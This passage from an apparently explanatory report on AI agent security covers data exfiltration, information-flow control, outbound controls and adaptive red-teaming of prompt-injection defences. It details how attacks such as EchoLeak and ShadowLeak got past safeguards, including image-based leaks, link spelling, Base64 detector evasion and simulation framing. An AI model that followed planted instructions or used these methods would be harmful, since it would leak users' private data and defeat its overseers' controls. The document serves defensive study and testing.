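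Blocking an assistant from communicating externally limits its usefulness the least, since it can still read everything and draft replies for employees to send. Copilot in Outlook works this way, according to Microsoft (2025) in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*.

A company can also create the trifecta by accident. Willison warns that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, and that even one tool may be enough to create it. GitHub's official MCP server, for example, could read public comments written by strangers, open private code and publish changes.

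Some developers think that better models are making this precaution unnecessary. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which doesn't require users to approve each action, the default in most Claude Code plans. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that a firm commissioned by Anthropic made 720 injection attempts against agents in this mode, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and that none succeeded.

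Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts the mode could stop an attack in which a software package's setup instructions tell the agent to run a second package that steals the data. Damianakis and Psounis report that practitioners generally assume no model is safe once an agent meets all three conditions. The 720 failures suggest that injections will succeed less often, but they don't rule out an attack unlike those in the 72 scenarios.

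### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have a person, or another reliable check, supervising it.

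Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, so its rule covers damage as well as theft. If the company stops the assistant from sending email but still lets it open support tickets, the assistant may no longer have the lethal trifecta, but it still has all three of Meta's properties. An attacker could make it fill the ticket system with false requests without stealing anything.

The rule also lets an agent change its configuration during a session. The assistant could research suppliers on the web without access to company data, then permanently lose its outside connections before opening private files. Any planted text would still be in its context, but the assistant would have no way to send the files out. Starting a new session also works, unless the assistant has saved the planted text in a note.

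Meta acknowledges that an agent can follow the rule and still cause harm. The agent may repeat misinformation, such as a false account number, or a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

### Ways for data to leave

A team has to find every route for outward communication before it can remove them all. The table matches the main routes to ATLAS, and "loose" again marks a partial match.

| Route | Example | Closest ATLAS entry |
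|---|---|---|
| Tool that sends or writes | The assistant emails the price list or adds it to a customer record | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) |
| Shared document | It pastes the list into a document a supplier can open | AML.T0086 |
| Web search or page request | It requests an address that contains the stolen text | Loose: AML.T0086 |
| Code with network access | A script it runs uploads files | AML.T0086 |
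| Image in an answer | The employee's browser loads an address that contains the text | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) |
| Link in an answer | The employee clicks such an address | Loose: AML.T0077 |
| Covert signal | It opens a ticket only if the answer to the attacker's question is yes | Loose: AML.T0086 |
| AI service used as a relay | Malware sends stolen data through an AI company's servers | The command and control tactic |

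Zenity describes AML.T0086 in terms of tools that can write data, so teams easily overlook web searches. A search only reads data, but it sends its query to an outside server. Willison recounts how, in September 2025, a researcher hid text in a PDF that made Notion's agent search for a web address containing a client list. The inventory should therefore include every tool that makes an outside request.

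The covert signal is one of the exfiltration methods Microsoft lists. It leaks only one bit each time, so it is too slow for stealing a document, but one bit could reveal whether the company plans to accept an offer.

SesameOp, the best-known case of an AI service used as a relay, didn't involve a hijacked agent. Microsoft (2025) found this malware in July 2025 while investigating intruders who had been inside an organisation's network for months. It used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building agents, as a mailbox:

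1. The malware checked an OpenAI account for encrypted commands from the intruders.
2. It decrypted the commands and ran them on the victim's computer.
3. It encrypted the results and posted them to the same account.

The account never used any of OpenAI's models, and the malware didn't exploit a flaw in the service. OpenAI disabled the account after Microsoft reported it. A firewall that allows connections to OpenAI would have let this traffic through, so Microsoft suggests also checking which programs make the connections. A program with no obvious reason to contact an AI service deserves investigation, even if many employees use that service.

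### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's mail, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security found it after about three months of studying how Copilot worked, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). They reported it to Microsoft in January 2025.

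*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that began with an email. The victim didn't need to open the email or click anything, and only had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question later. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim's researchers made it likely that Copilot would retrieve the email. They divided it into sections on common topics, such as staff leave, and repeated the attack's instructions in each one.

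The attack then got past five safeguards:

1. **Injection detector.** The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's classifier missed it.
2. **Link filter.** The instructions made Copilot put the most sensitive text it had into a web address. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but the filter didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
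3. **The need for a click.** The researchers had Copilot write the address as an image, which a browser tries to load automatically.
4. **List of allowed image sites.** The browser would load images only from approved sites. One was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address given to it, so it carried the stolen text to the researchers' server.
5. **Source references.** Copilot normally showed where its information came from, but the email told its recipient never to refer to it.

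The employee would have seen an answer that didn't mention the attacker's email, and might also have seen a broken image. The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation and any mail or files retrieved for the question, but it couldn't copy the whole mailbox at once.

Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April, but found further problems in May. It completed the fix on its own servers that month, so customers didn't have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft has since begun removing the unusual links and embedded images from incoming outside content. It also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside mail in some situations. These changes make leaks harder, but they don't make the model immune to injection. Microsoft says it designs its systems assuming that some injections will succeed.

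No customer is known to have been harmed by EchoLeak. Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed the flaw before customers were affected. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft's advisory, nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. In the GCVE (2025) vulnerability record, an assessment by the US agency CISA lists exploitation as "none". When Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, they mean that it worked on a real product.

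The record also has two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US vulnerability database. These scores describe how serious an attack could be and are not evidence that one took place.

Ravia, whose company sells protection for AI systems, believes administrators could not have prevented the attack by changing any setting. They might still have limited the loss, because Microsoft lets customers label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them.

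Aim's attack relied on the employee's browser, but an agent can leak data without it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail. Hidden text in an email made the agent find sensitive mail, put it in a web address and open that address. The request came from the provider's servers, so the company's own computers might have had no record of it. The provider fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of public victims. A company that uses a hosted agent therefore needs controls and logs from the provider as well as its own firewall.

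### Information-flow control

In EchoLeak, an outsider's email could direct what Copilot did with confidential files because the email and the files were in the same context. Information-flow control labels them differently, and ordinary software checks the labels before data leaves.

Each item of data gets a secrecy label, which lists who may read it, and a trust label, which shows whether it came from a trusted source. For example, a price list might be trusted and readable by Ana, Ben and Carla. An email from outside would be untrusted.

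**Carry the labels through each operation.** If the assistant combines two items, only people allowed to read both may read the result. Suppose Ben, Carla and Dev may read a sales report. The readers of a summary of the report and the price list are then

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

A summary of two items is untrusted if either item is untrusted. Since nobody can reliably tell which part of the context influenced a model's output, the output normally gets the combined labels of everything the model read.

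Before any data leaves, the software checks the labels to confirm that every recipient is an allowed reader and that no untrusted text influenced the decision to send.

The handbook attack fails both checks. The outsider isn't allowed to read the mail about prices, and the request to send it came from an untrusted passage.

A company needs both checks. The secrecy check alone would not stop a hijacked assistant from sending misleading mail to colleagues. If the company used only the trust check, an employee could have the assistant send a confidential document outside, which may be a mistake or may be what the company wants.

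Strict trust labels soon interfere with ordinary work. Once the assistant has read one outside email, all its later decisions are labeled untrusted, so it can't take any important action for the rest of the task.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text from the main model, much as CaMeL does. The main model can tell a tool to forward "email 1" without reading the email. When the text needs to be read, a second model without tools reads it.

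Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what the text contains. If an employee asks it to schedule any meeting requested by email, it must first check whether an email contains a request. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, which is too short to contain an instruction. The company may then let the main model act on that answer. Unlike CaMeL, which fixes its plan in advance, FIDES can choose its next step after each result.

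### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o. They compared it with an ordinary agent, with and without the label checks. The last four columns show the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
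| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly. AgentDojo scored three attacks against FIDES with checks as successful, but the researchers rejected all three after inspecting them by hand, for reasons such as the policy having blocked the harmful call.

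The checks stopped the attacks, and hiding text helped the agent complete more tasks under those checks. With the checks on, FIDES completed an average of about 50% of tasks across the four workplaces and the ordinary agent completed about 42%, a difference Costa and colleagues report as 8% more tasks. The ordinary agent averaged 84% without checks, so a company that replaced it with FIDES and the checks might see a drop of about 34 percentage points.

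With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed some of the lost tasks. It completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent grew to 16%. Both models are now old, so current ones may do better. However, the policies are meant to block some AgentDojo tasks, such as making a payment by following instructions in a file.

The labels in this test were also unusually accurate, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company has to guess which fields attackers will use. If it wrongly labels a folder of suppliers' documents as trusted, any text an attacker plants there will pass the trust check.

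Some leaks remain even with correct labels. FIDES controls the data an agent sends, but an outsider may learn something from which tools it calls or when it calls them. Preventing this would mean that once the agent has read anything confidential, most actions visible to outsiders would be banned. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it wouldn't address the changed description in the WhatsApp demonstration.

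### Controls on the way out

Most companies can't rebuild their agents around labels straight away, but they can add simpler controls. The assessments here are judgements based on how the controls work and on published attacks. No study has compared all five controls.

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Destination allowlist | Mail and requests to unknown addresses | An allowed site that stores data for an attacker |
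| Remote image blocking | Leaks when someone opens an answer or message | Links and tool calls |
| Scoped credentials | Access to data the task doesn't need | Theft of data the task does need |
| Pattern-based detection | Recognisable data, such as card numbers | Encoded text and secrets with no fixed format |
| Canary records | Nothing by themselves, but they can reveal a theft | Thefts that don't include a canary |

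#### Destination allowlists

An allowlist is the strongest of these controls for the company assistant, which mostly writes to the same people. It is weaker for web access because one site can serve many customers, including attackers. Willison describes three lists that failed:

- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, could connect only to listed sites. In January 2026 researchers showed that planted text could make it upload a user's files to Anthropic's own site, using the attacker's account.
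- The browser in Google's Antigravity coding tool had a default list that included a site where anyone can record incoming requests. An attacker could send passwords there and read them later.
- Salesforce allowed its agent's answers to load images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers bought the domain and received customers' details.

So the company should limit which accounts the agent can use, as well as which sites it can reach. If the agent needs a storage service, a gateway outside the agent could add the company's own key to each request and reject any other key. Each entry on the list also needs an owner who checks that the company still needs it and that the domain hasn't changed hands.

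A stricter approach is to stop the agent from constructing web addresses. Anthropic's web-fetching tool for Claude could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. This blocked the usual trick of adding stolen text to an address, but the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened.

In July 2026 a researcher used this exception to get the user's name, city and employer. A page offered one link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the answer by choosing links. An eight-letter name takes eight requests, all to addresses the attacker prepared in advance. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

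#### Blocking remote images

The assistant rarely needs images from outside servers, so blocking them has little effect on its usefulness. The block has to cover everything the assistant writes, including emails to its own user. In May 2026 researchers showed that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send its user an email without asking for approval. When the user opened it, an image could leak links that let the attacker download the user's files. An allowlist of recipients would not have stopped this email because it went only to the user.

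Links need similar treatment. The program can show the full address as plain text, or remove addresses that aren't on the allowlist. It should check links and images after converting the model's text for display, because a filter that searches the text for one way of writing a link may miss another, as in EchoLeak.

#### Scoped credentials

Scoped credentials limit what an attacker can reach. In its guidance on indirect injection, Microsoft recommends giving agents short-lived privileges only when they need them and revoking those privileges after each use. For example, when an employee asks about one supplier, the assistant might get access to that supplier's mail for ten minutes. If a planted instruction told the assistant to collect all mail about prices, it could retrieve only that supplier's messages.

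OpenAI advises having the service that holds the data enforce this limit, so that it still works when the agent is mistaken or misaligned. Coding agents often need their own passwords. Willison suggests giving them passwords for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen password does less damage.

#### Detecting leaks by pattern

Leak detectors search outgoing text for strings such as card numbers, passwords and the words "price list". They can catch accidental leaks and careless attackers. But Base64, a common encoding, turns "price list" into "cHJpY2UgbGlzdA==", which a simple search won't match. A better detector can decode Base64, but the attacker could instead ask the model to write each digit as a word, translate the text or split it across several messages.

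Many secrets have no pattern, such as a plan to leave a supplier, which may be one ordinary sentence. A legitimate invoice, meanwhile, may contain several account numbers. The company should therefore use this control to catch mistakes, not as its main control against theft by an agent.

#### Canary records

A canary record is a false entry that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as an invented customer with an email address that appears nowhere else. If mail arrives at that address, someone has probably taken the record. This can work even if the data was encoded when it left, because the thief has to decode the address to use it. Giving each document store its own canary helps identify which store leaked.

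Canaries are much better at revealing bulk theft than small, targeted theft. If ten of the assistant's 10,000 passages are canaries, a random set of 1,000 stolen passages has about a 65% chance of including at least one. For a random set of five, the chance is about 0.5%. An injected agent often takes only a few relevant passages, so an untouched canary is weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

#### Strict limits for some employees

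Vendors have begun to offer stricter limits as an option. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026, restricts outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker, though prompt injections can still affect ChatGPT's answers. Willison approves of the design because the restrictions don't depend on a model's judgement, but he infers that the default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker.

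OpenAI's security chief says the mode isn't meant for everyone because it makes ChatGPT less useful. The company could divide its own staff similarly. The finance team's assistant could read supplier mail but have no web access and no way to send anything outside. The marketing team's assistant could browse freely but have no access to the mailbox or company documents.

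## Testing controls against attackers who adapt

A control that stops nearly every attack in a published test set can still fail against an attacker who knows about it and keeps trying. Several defences that let through 1% or 2% of the attacks in a fixed set failed more than 95% of the time once researchers designed attacks to beat them.

### A test procedure

Suppose the company has added an injection detector to its assistant and wants to know how much it helps. The team should use a copy of the assistant with invented mail and no connection to real systems. It could then proceed as follows:

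1. **Define the attacker's goal** so that ordinary software can check it, for example "a figure from the price list reaches an outside address".
2. **State the attacker's access.** This includes what they can write (an email, but not a company document), what they can see afterwards and what they know about the detector.
3. **Set the number of attempts** and the time allowed.
4. **Measure ordinary work.** Give the assistant a set of normal tasks with the detector off, then on.
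5. **Run known attacks**, again with the detector off and on. If few succeed with it off, the attacks are too weak to say much about the detector.
6. **Let the attackers revise.** Explain how the detector works and let them change their attacks after each failure.
7. **Try the best attacks on new tasks**, several times each, in case they only suit the tasks the attackers practised on.
8. **Report each goal separately**, with the number of attempts and the ordinary tasks the detector disrupted.

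The second step greatly affects the result. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect the model's internals, those who see its output with probabilities attached, and those who see only the final text. Someone emailing the company assistant may see nothing unless it replies. It still makes sense to give testers more access than that, because a real attacker may be able to buy the same product and practise on their own copy.

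### NIST's hijacking test

In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the results of a test much like this one in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI attacked the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The model resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor had.

CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model using a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks, then ran them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target company.

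CAISI also tested five attacker goals separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but attackers often succeeded in running a malicious program and rarely in stealing the files. Reporting only the average would hide this difference.

When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some attacks must have failed repeatedly. The model is now two years old, and its percentages are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The jump from 11% to 81% is still a good reason to distrust a low score based only on old attacks.

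### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues applied the same idea to 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient method, which uses the model's internal calculations to choose better tokens.
- A language model that they trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that worked.
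- A search program, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attacks.
- People, more than 500 of whom entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers chose whichever automated method seemed most likely to beat each defence. Ten of the defences address prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its safety rules.

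| Kind of defence | Name | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting; repeating the user's request | Above 95% |
| Prompt wording | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training | StruQ; Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Detector | ProtectAI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
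| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker had details of how it works. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a dummy task. If the agent makes the same tool calls, MELON attributes them to planted text. The search program beat MELON 76% of the time without these details. After the researchers supplied them, it found wording that took effect only in the first run, and succeeded 95% of the time.

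The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so these rates can't be used to rank them. The search program also received each detector's confidence score, which an outsider usually wouldn't have. But the human attackers had less information and still beat every challenge they faced.

All 12 defences are meant to influence the model or recognise bad text. The study didn't test defences that limit what tools may do, such as Progent, which held up in Ma and colleagues' adaptive test.

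### People or programs as attackers

On a selection of challenges that both attempted, Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded in 69%, while the people as a group succeeded in all of them. More recently, OpenAI's GPT-Red did far better than human testers against GPT-5.1, which suggests that hiring people is not always the better choice for a company.

The Decoder reports that GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI-powered vending machine in OpenAI's office, changing prices and cancelling other customers' orders. Separately, OpenAI's automated testing of its Atlas browser agent found a new class of injections, and the company retrained the model and strengthened the safeguards around it.

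A company without access to such a program can still have a language model revise attacks, then give a few skilled people the cases it couldn't solve. If both fail, that is stronger evidence that the control works than a failure by either alone.

### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built around an email assistant much like the company's. Each participant wrote an email, and a simulated user asked the assistant for a summary or an answer. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address and no defence detected the attack. At the two harder levels, the assistant's search also had to retrieve the email from a larger collection. The hardest level required stealing a profit forecast from another email.

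The participants knew which defences they faced, but not the assistant's hidden instructions or the exact name of its mail tool. They couldn't see its answers, but they learned which steps of each attack had worked.

In the main phase, 292 teams made about 371,000 submissions. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of them, and the defences missed 180,000 of those. Only 7,200 of the undetected emails made the assistant call the mail tool, and about 3,000 made it use the right address and content, which is less than 1% of all submissions. Damianakis and Psounis report about 2%, but they count only distinct submissions and include those from a second competition.

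Of the emails that the defences missed, 4% had got the assistant to call the mail tool, compared with 19% of those they caught. Attackers apparently had to weaken their instructions to make them look innocent.

These numbers make the defences look strong. The share of teams that eventually succeeded gives a different impression. At the hardest level, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model, it was:

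| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker, which looks for a change of task in a model's internal activity | 44% |
| A language model judging each email | 32% |
| All of them together | 17% |

Across all levels, teams that beat the text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before succeeding, and teams that beat the judge made 506. A few very persistent teams pushed these averages up. A program could easily make 506 attempts, and an attacker who finds one working email can send it to other people who use the same assistant.

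So the success rate per attempt partly measures how much practice the attackers needed, since most failed submissions are drafts. The same pattern appeared in the 2026 competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, where participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios even though only 0.5% of their attempts succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an even larger gap. About 3% of the 1.8 million attacks in its competition succeeded, but a benchmark built from the data reached almost 100% success against every agent tested.

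The 2026 competition gave attackers unusual help by letting them see the whole conversation before the attack and know exactly which tool call to target, so its attack success rates are an upper limit for single-turn attacks. However, most scenarios also required the agent's final answer to give no sign of the attack, which made success harder.

### How many failed attacks are enough?

Suppose the testers make 100 attempts on the company assistant and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate 100 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time:

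(1 − 0.03)^100 ≈ 0.05.

Statisticians call 3% the 95% upper bound. A quick way to estimate it is to divide three by the number of attempts. If the true rate were 3%, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.03)^50 ≈ 78%.

To keep that probability below 5%, the company would need to hold the attacker's success rate to about 0.1% per attempt. To support a claim that it had done so, it would need to test around 2,900 attempts without a success.

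Attempts are rarely independent, so a test may contain less evidence than its size suggests. If the 720 failed attempts on Claude Code's auto mode were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. But they came from only 72 scenarios. If attempts in the same scenario nearly always have the same result, the evidence is closer to that of 72 independent attempts, and the bound is about 4%.

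Second, repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks:

| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is close at ten attempts but badly wrong at 100. A team that cares about 100 attempts should test 100, because it can't predict the result from single-attempt tests.

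Testing should also cover each setting in which the agent works. VentureBeat quotes figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

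The 3% bound applies to attacks like the 100 the testers tried, and none of this arithmetic covers kinds of attack they didn't think of.

### Adding a second layer

Companies often combine controls, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If one detector misses 10% of attacks, a second misses 20%, and their failures are independent, 2% of attacks (0.10 × 0.20) get past both. If every attack that gets past the first detector also gets past the second, 10% get past both, and the second adds no protection.

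The LLMail-Inject data show how far real detectors are from being independent. Abdelnabi and colleagues reran several detectors on the 25,323 main-phase attacks that had made the assistant call its mail tool. The third column is the product of the detectors' separate miss rates.

| Detectors | Separate miss rates | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 39.6%, 23.9% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
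| TaskTracker on Phi-3 and on Phi-4 | 23.9%, 11.9% | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Those three and the judge | 39.6%, 23.9%, 11.9%, 0.6% | 0.007% | 0.2% |

The first pair came fairly close to the prediction. The two versions of TaskTracker did much worse than predicted, presumably because they work the same way and miss similar attacks. About 50 attacks got past all four detectors, whereas multiplying their miss rates gives about two.

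Nasr and colleagues found that stacking detectors did not fix the underlying weakness, as their attacks still got through several at once. But in the second phase of LLMail-Inject, which used stronger defences, nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. Those attackers had five weeks and no access to the detectors' scores, which may explain the difference. The organisers also changed several defences at once, so it is unclear which change helped most.

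The company should therefore test the layers together, against attackers who know about all of them, and choose layers that fail for different reasons. Rewording an email may fool two detectors, but it won't add the attacker's address to a fixed list of permitted recipients.

### Attacks that benchmarks leave out

A team will usually take its known attacks from a public benchmark, which may contain only a few kinds of attack. *PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts injections into six classes by how the attacker constructs the text. A language model labeled thousands of attack templates, and one of the researchers checked 300 by hand and mostly agreed with the labels. An attack can belong to several classes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

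| What the injected text does | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | 13 benchmarks together | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives or changes an instruction | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Imitates a trusted source through its format | 94% | 82% | 35% | 76% |
| Disguises its wording, for example by encoding it | 8% | 9% | 5% | 69% |
| Gives a reason to comply, such as authority or urgency | 89% | 64% | 29% | 67% |
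| Invents a role or situation for the model | 0% | 0% | 14% | 4% |
| Dictates the form of the response | 0% | 0% | 8% | 12% |

The biggest difference is disguised text, which attackers facing real defences in LLMail-Inject used constantly and AgentDojo hardly tests. LLMail-Inject is only one competition, though, and different defences might have led attackers to other methods. Damianakis and Psounis found disguised wording in only one of 13 publicly disclosed incidents, or two counting a variant.

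The last column may also understate the importance of invented situations. In the 2026 competition, one template that presented the conversation as a simulation worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models, with only small changes. A company that tested only with AgentDojo would not have tried this kind of attack.

Varied attacks succeed more often even when nobody adapts them to the target model. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their competition on models that hadn't taken part. Against Meta SecAlign, 32% of these attacks succeeded, compared with less than 5% on earlier benchmarks. Against GPT-5, 23% succeeded, compared with at most 0.2% on agent benchmarks.

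How useful an attack is to replay depends partly on which model it originally beat. The 44 benchmark attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models in the 2026 competition. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same pattern. A company that moves its assistant to a stronger model therefore learns little from rerunning attacks that worked on the old one.

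### Adaptive tests for each of the four threats

Research on adaptive attacks has concentrated on prompt injection, so it covers the four threats unevenly:

| Threat | Adaptive results | What remains mostly untested |
|---|---|---|
| Tool abuse | Many, including CAISI's test and both competitions | Approval screens and sandboxes |
| Data exfiltration | Some, including LLMail-Inject's hardest level | Allowlists, image blocking and leak detectors |
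| Retrieval poisoning | A few | Controls on memory, and most filters for false facts |
| Model poisoning | None for the backdoor scanners in this field covered above | Scanners, data filters and retraining |

Researchers have bypassed specific allowlists and image filters meant to prevent exfiltration in real products, as with EchoLeak. These cases show that a determined attacker can get data past such controls, but not how often attempts succeed.

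Most of the retrieval results come from tests of single defences, such as Jiao and colleagues' test of GuardRAG. In the LLMail-Inject competition, attackers could nearly always get an email retrieved. But the emails contained instructions, so the competition provides little evidence about a passage that only gives a false account number.

Researchers tested the backdoor scanners on fixed sets of tampered models, so nobody saw a scanner's verdict, changed the backdoor and tried again. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly broken backdoor and poisoning defences for other kinds of machine learning, which is a reason to expect that these scanners can be broken too. Until someone tests them against attackers who adapt, a company should record its model scanner as tested against known backdoors only.

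## Scoring how well a control set covers the techniques

A coverage score depends on what the scorer accepts as a control. The same company assistant could score 92% if a written policy counts as a control, and 17% if each control must have withstood attackers who adapt. Most published coverage scores come from reading documents, so they are poor evidence of how often an attack would fail.

### Four standards of coverage

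A team can avoid this confusion by scoring every technique against four standards, each harder to meet than the one before:

| Standard | What the team must show | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | A policy or design names a control for the technique | Nobody has built the control |
| Installed | The control is running on every route the technique can use | It may not stop the attack |
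| Tested on known attacks | Published attacks succeed without the control and fail with it | A reworded attack may succeed |
| Tested on adaptive attacks | Attackers who know about the control, and can revise their attempts, stay below a success rate the team set in advance | Someone may find a new method |

A technique that can arrive by several routes gets the lowest standard met on any of them, so if the injection detector has been tested only on email, indirect injection stays at "installed". A control that fails a test stays at the standard it had already met. If the company replaces its model, it has to repeat the tests of any control that depends on how the model behaves.

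Suppose the team scores 12 techniques for the company assistant. These results are invented:

| Technique | Control | Highest standard met |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | List of permitted recipients | Adaptive attacks |
| LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | Blocking of remote images and links | Adaptive attacks |
| Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Detector | Known attacks |
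| AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Narrow permissions for each task | Known attacks |
| RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) | Search for passwords in the store | Known attacks |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) | Fingerprints of approved tool definitions | Known attacks |
| RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Review of outside documents | Installed |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | User confirmation of each note | Installed |
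| Poisoned tool in the supply chain (AML.T0010.005) | Pinned versions | Installed |
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Written assurance from the vendor | Documented |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | Policy of treating fetched text as untrusted | Documented |
| Agentic Resource Consumption (AML.T0034.002) | None | None |

The percentage falls as the standard rises:

| Standard required | Techniques covered | Coverage |
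|---|---|---|
| Documented | 11 of 12 | 92% |
| Installed | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Tested on known attacks | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| Tested on adaptive attacks | 2 of 12 | 17% |

All four percentages describe the same assistant on the same day, so anyone quoting one should name the standard behind it. Readers who see "92% coverage" without a standard should assume the figure refers to documented coverage.

The percentages also weight every technique equally. The ranking rule used earlier gave six of these techniques between 3 points (resource consumption) and 27 points (exfiltration through a tool), for a total of 81. Of the six, only exfiltration has a control that passed adaptive testing, so coverage is 17% by count and 33% by points. If the only control that passed had been for resource consumption, coverage would still be 17% by count but only 4% by points. Reporting both figures shows whether the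 team dealt with the serious techniques first.

A team can raise its score without improving its controls by leaving techniques out. It might drop training data poisoning because the vendor handles training, and resource consumption because the bills are small. Coverage at the highest standard would then rise from 17% to 20%. Reviewers should therefore ask which techniques the team excluded and why.

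### How ATLAS links techniques to mitigations

ATLAS links techniques to the mitigations that MITRE considers relevant, and one mitigation can appear under many techniques. A team can use these links to find candidate controls, but a link alone supports only a score of "documented".

A mapping can easily reach full coverage, as *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) illustrates. The paper proposes a framework with seven security layers and validates it by matching the layers to 12 ATLAS tactics. Every tactic matches at least one layer, so the framework covers 100% of them, though no control was tested. The 12 also leave out ATLAS's two AI-specific tactics.

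Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, get more out of the links by requiring evidence for each control. Their method works like this:

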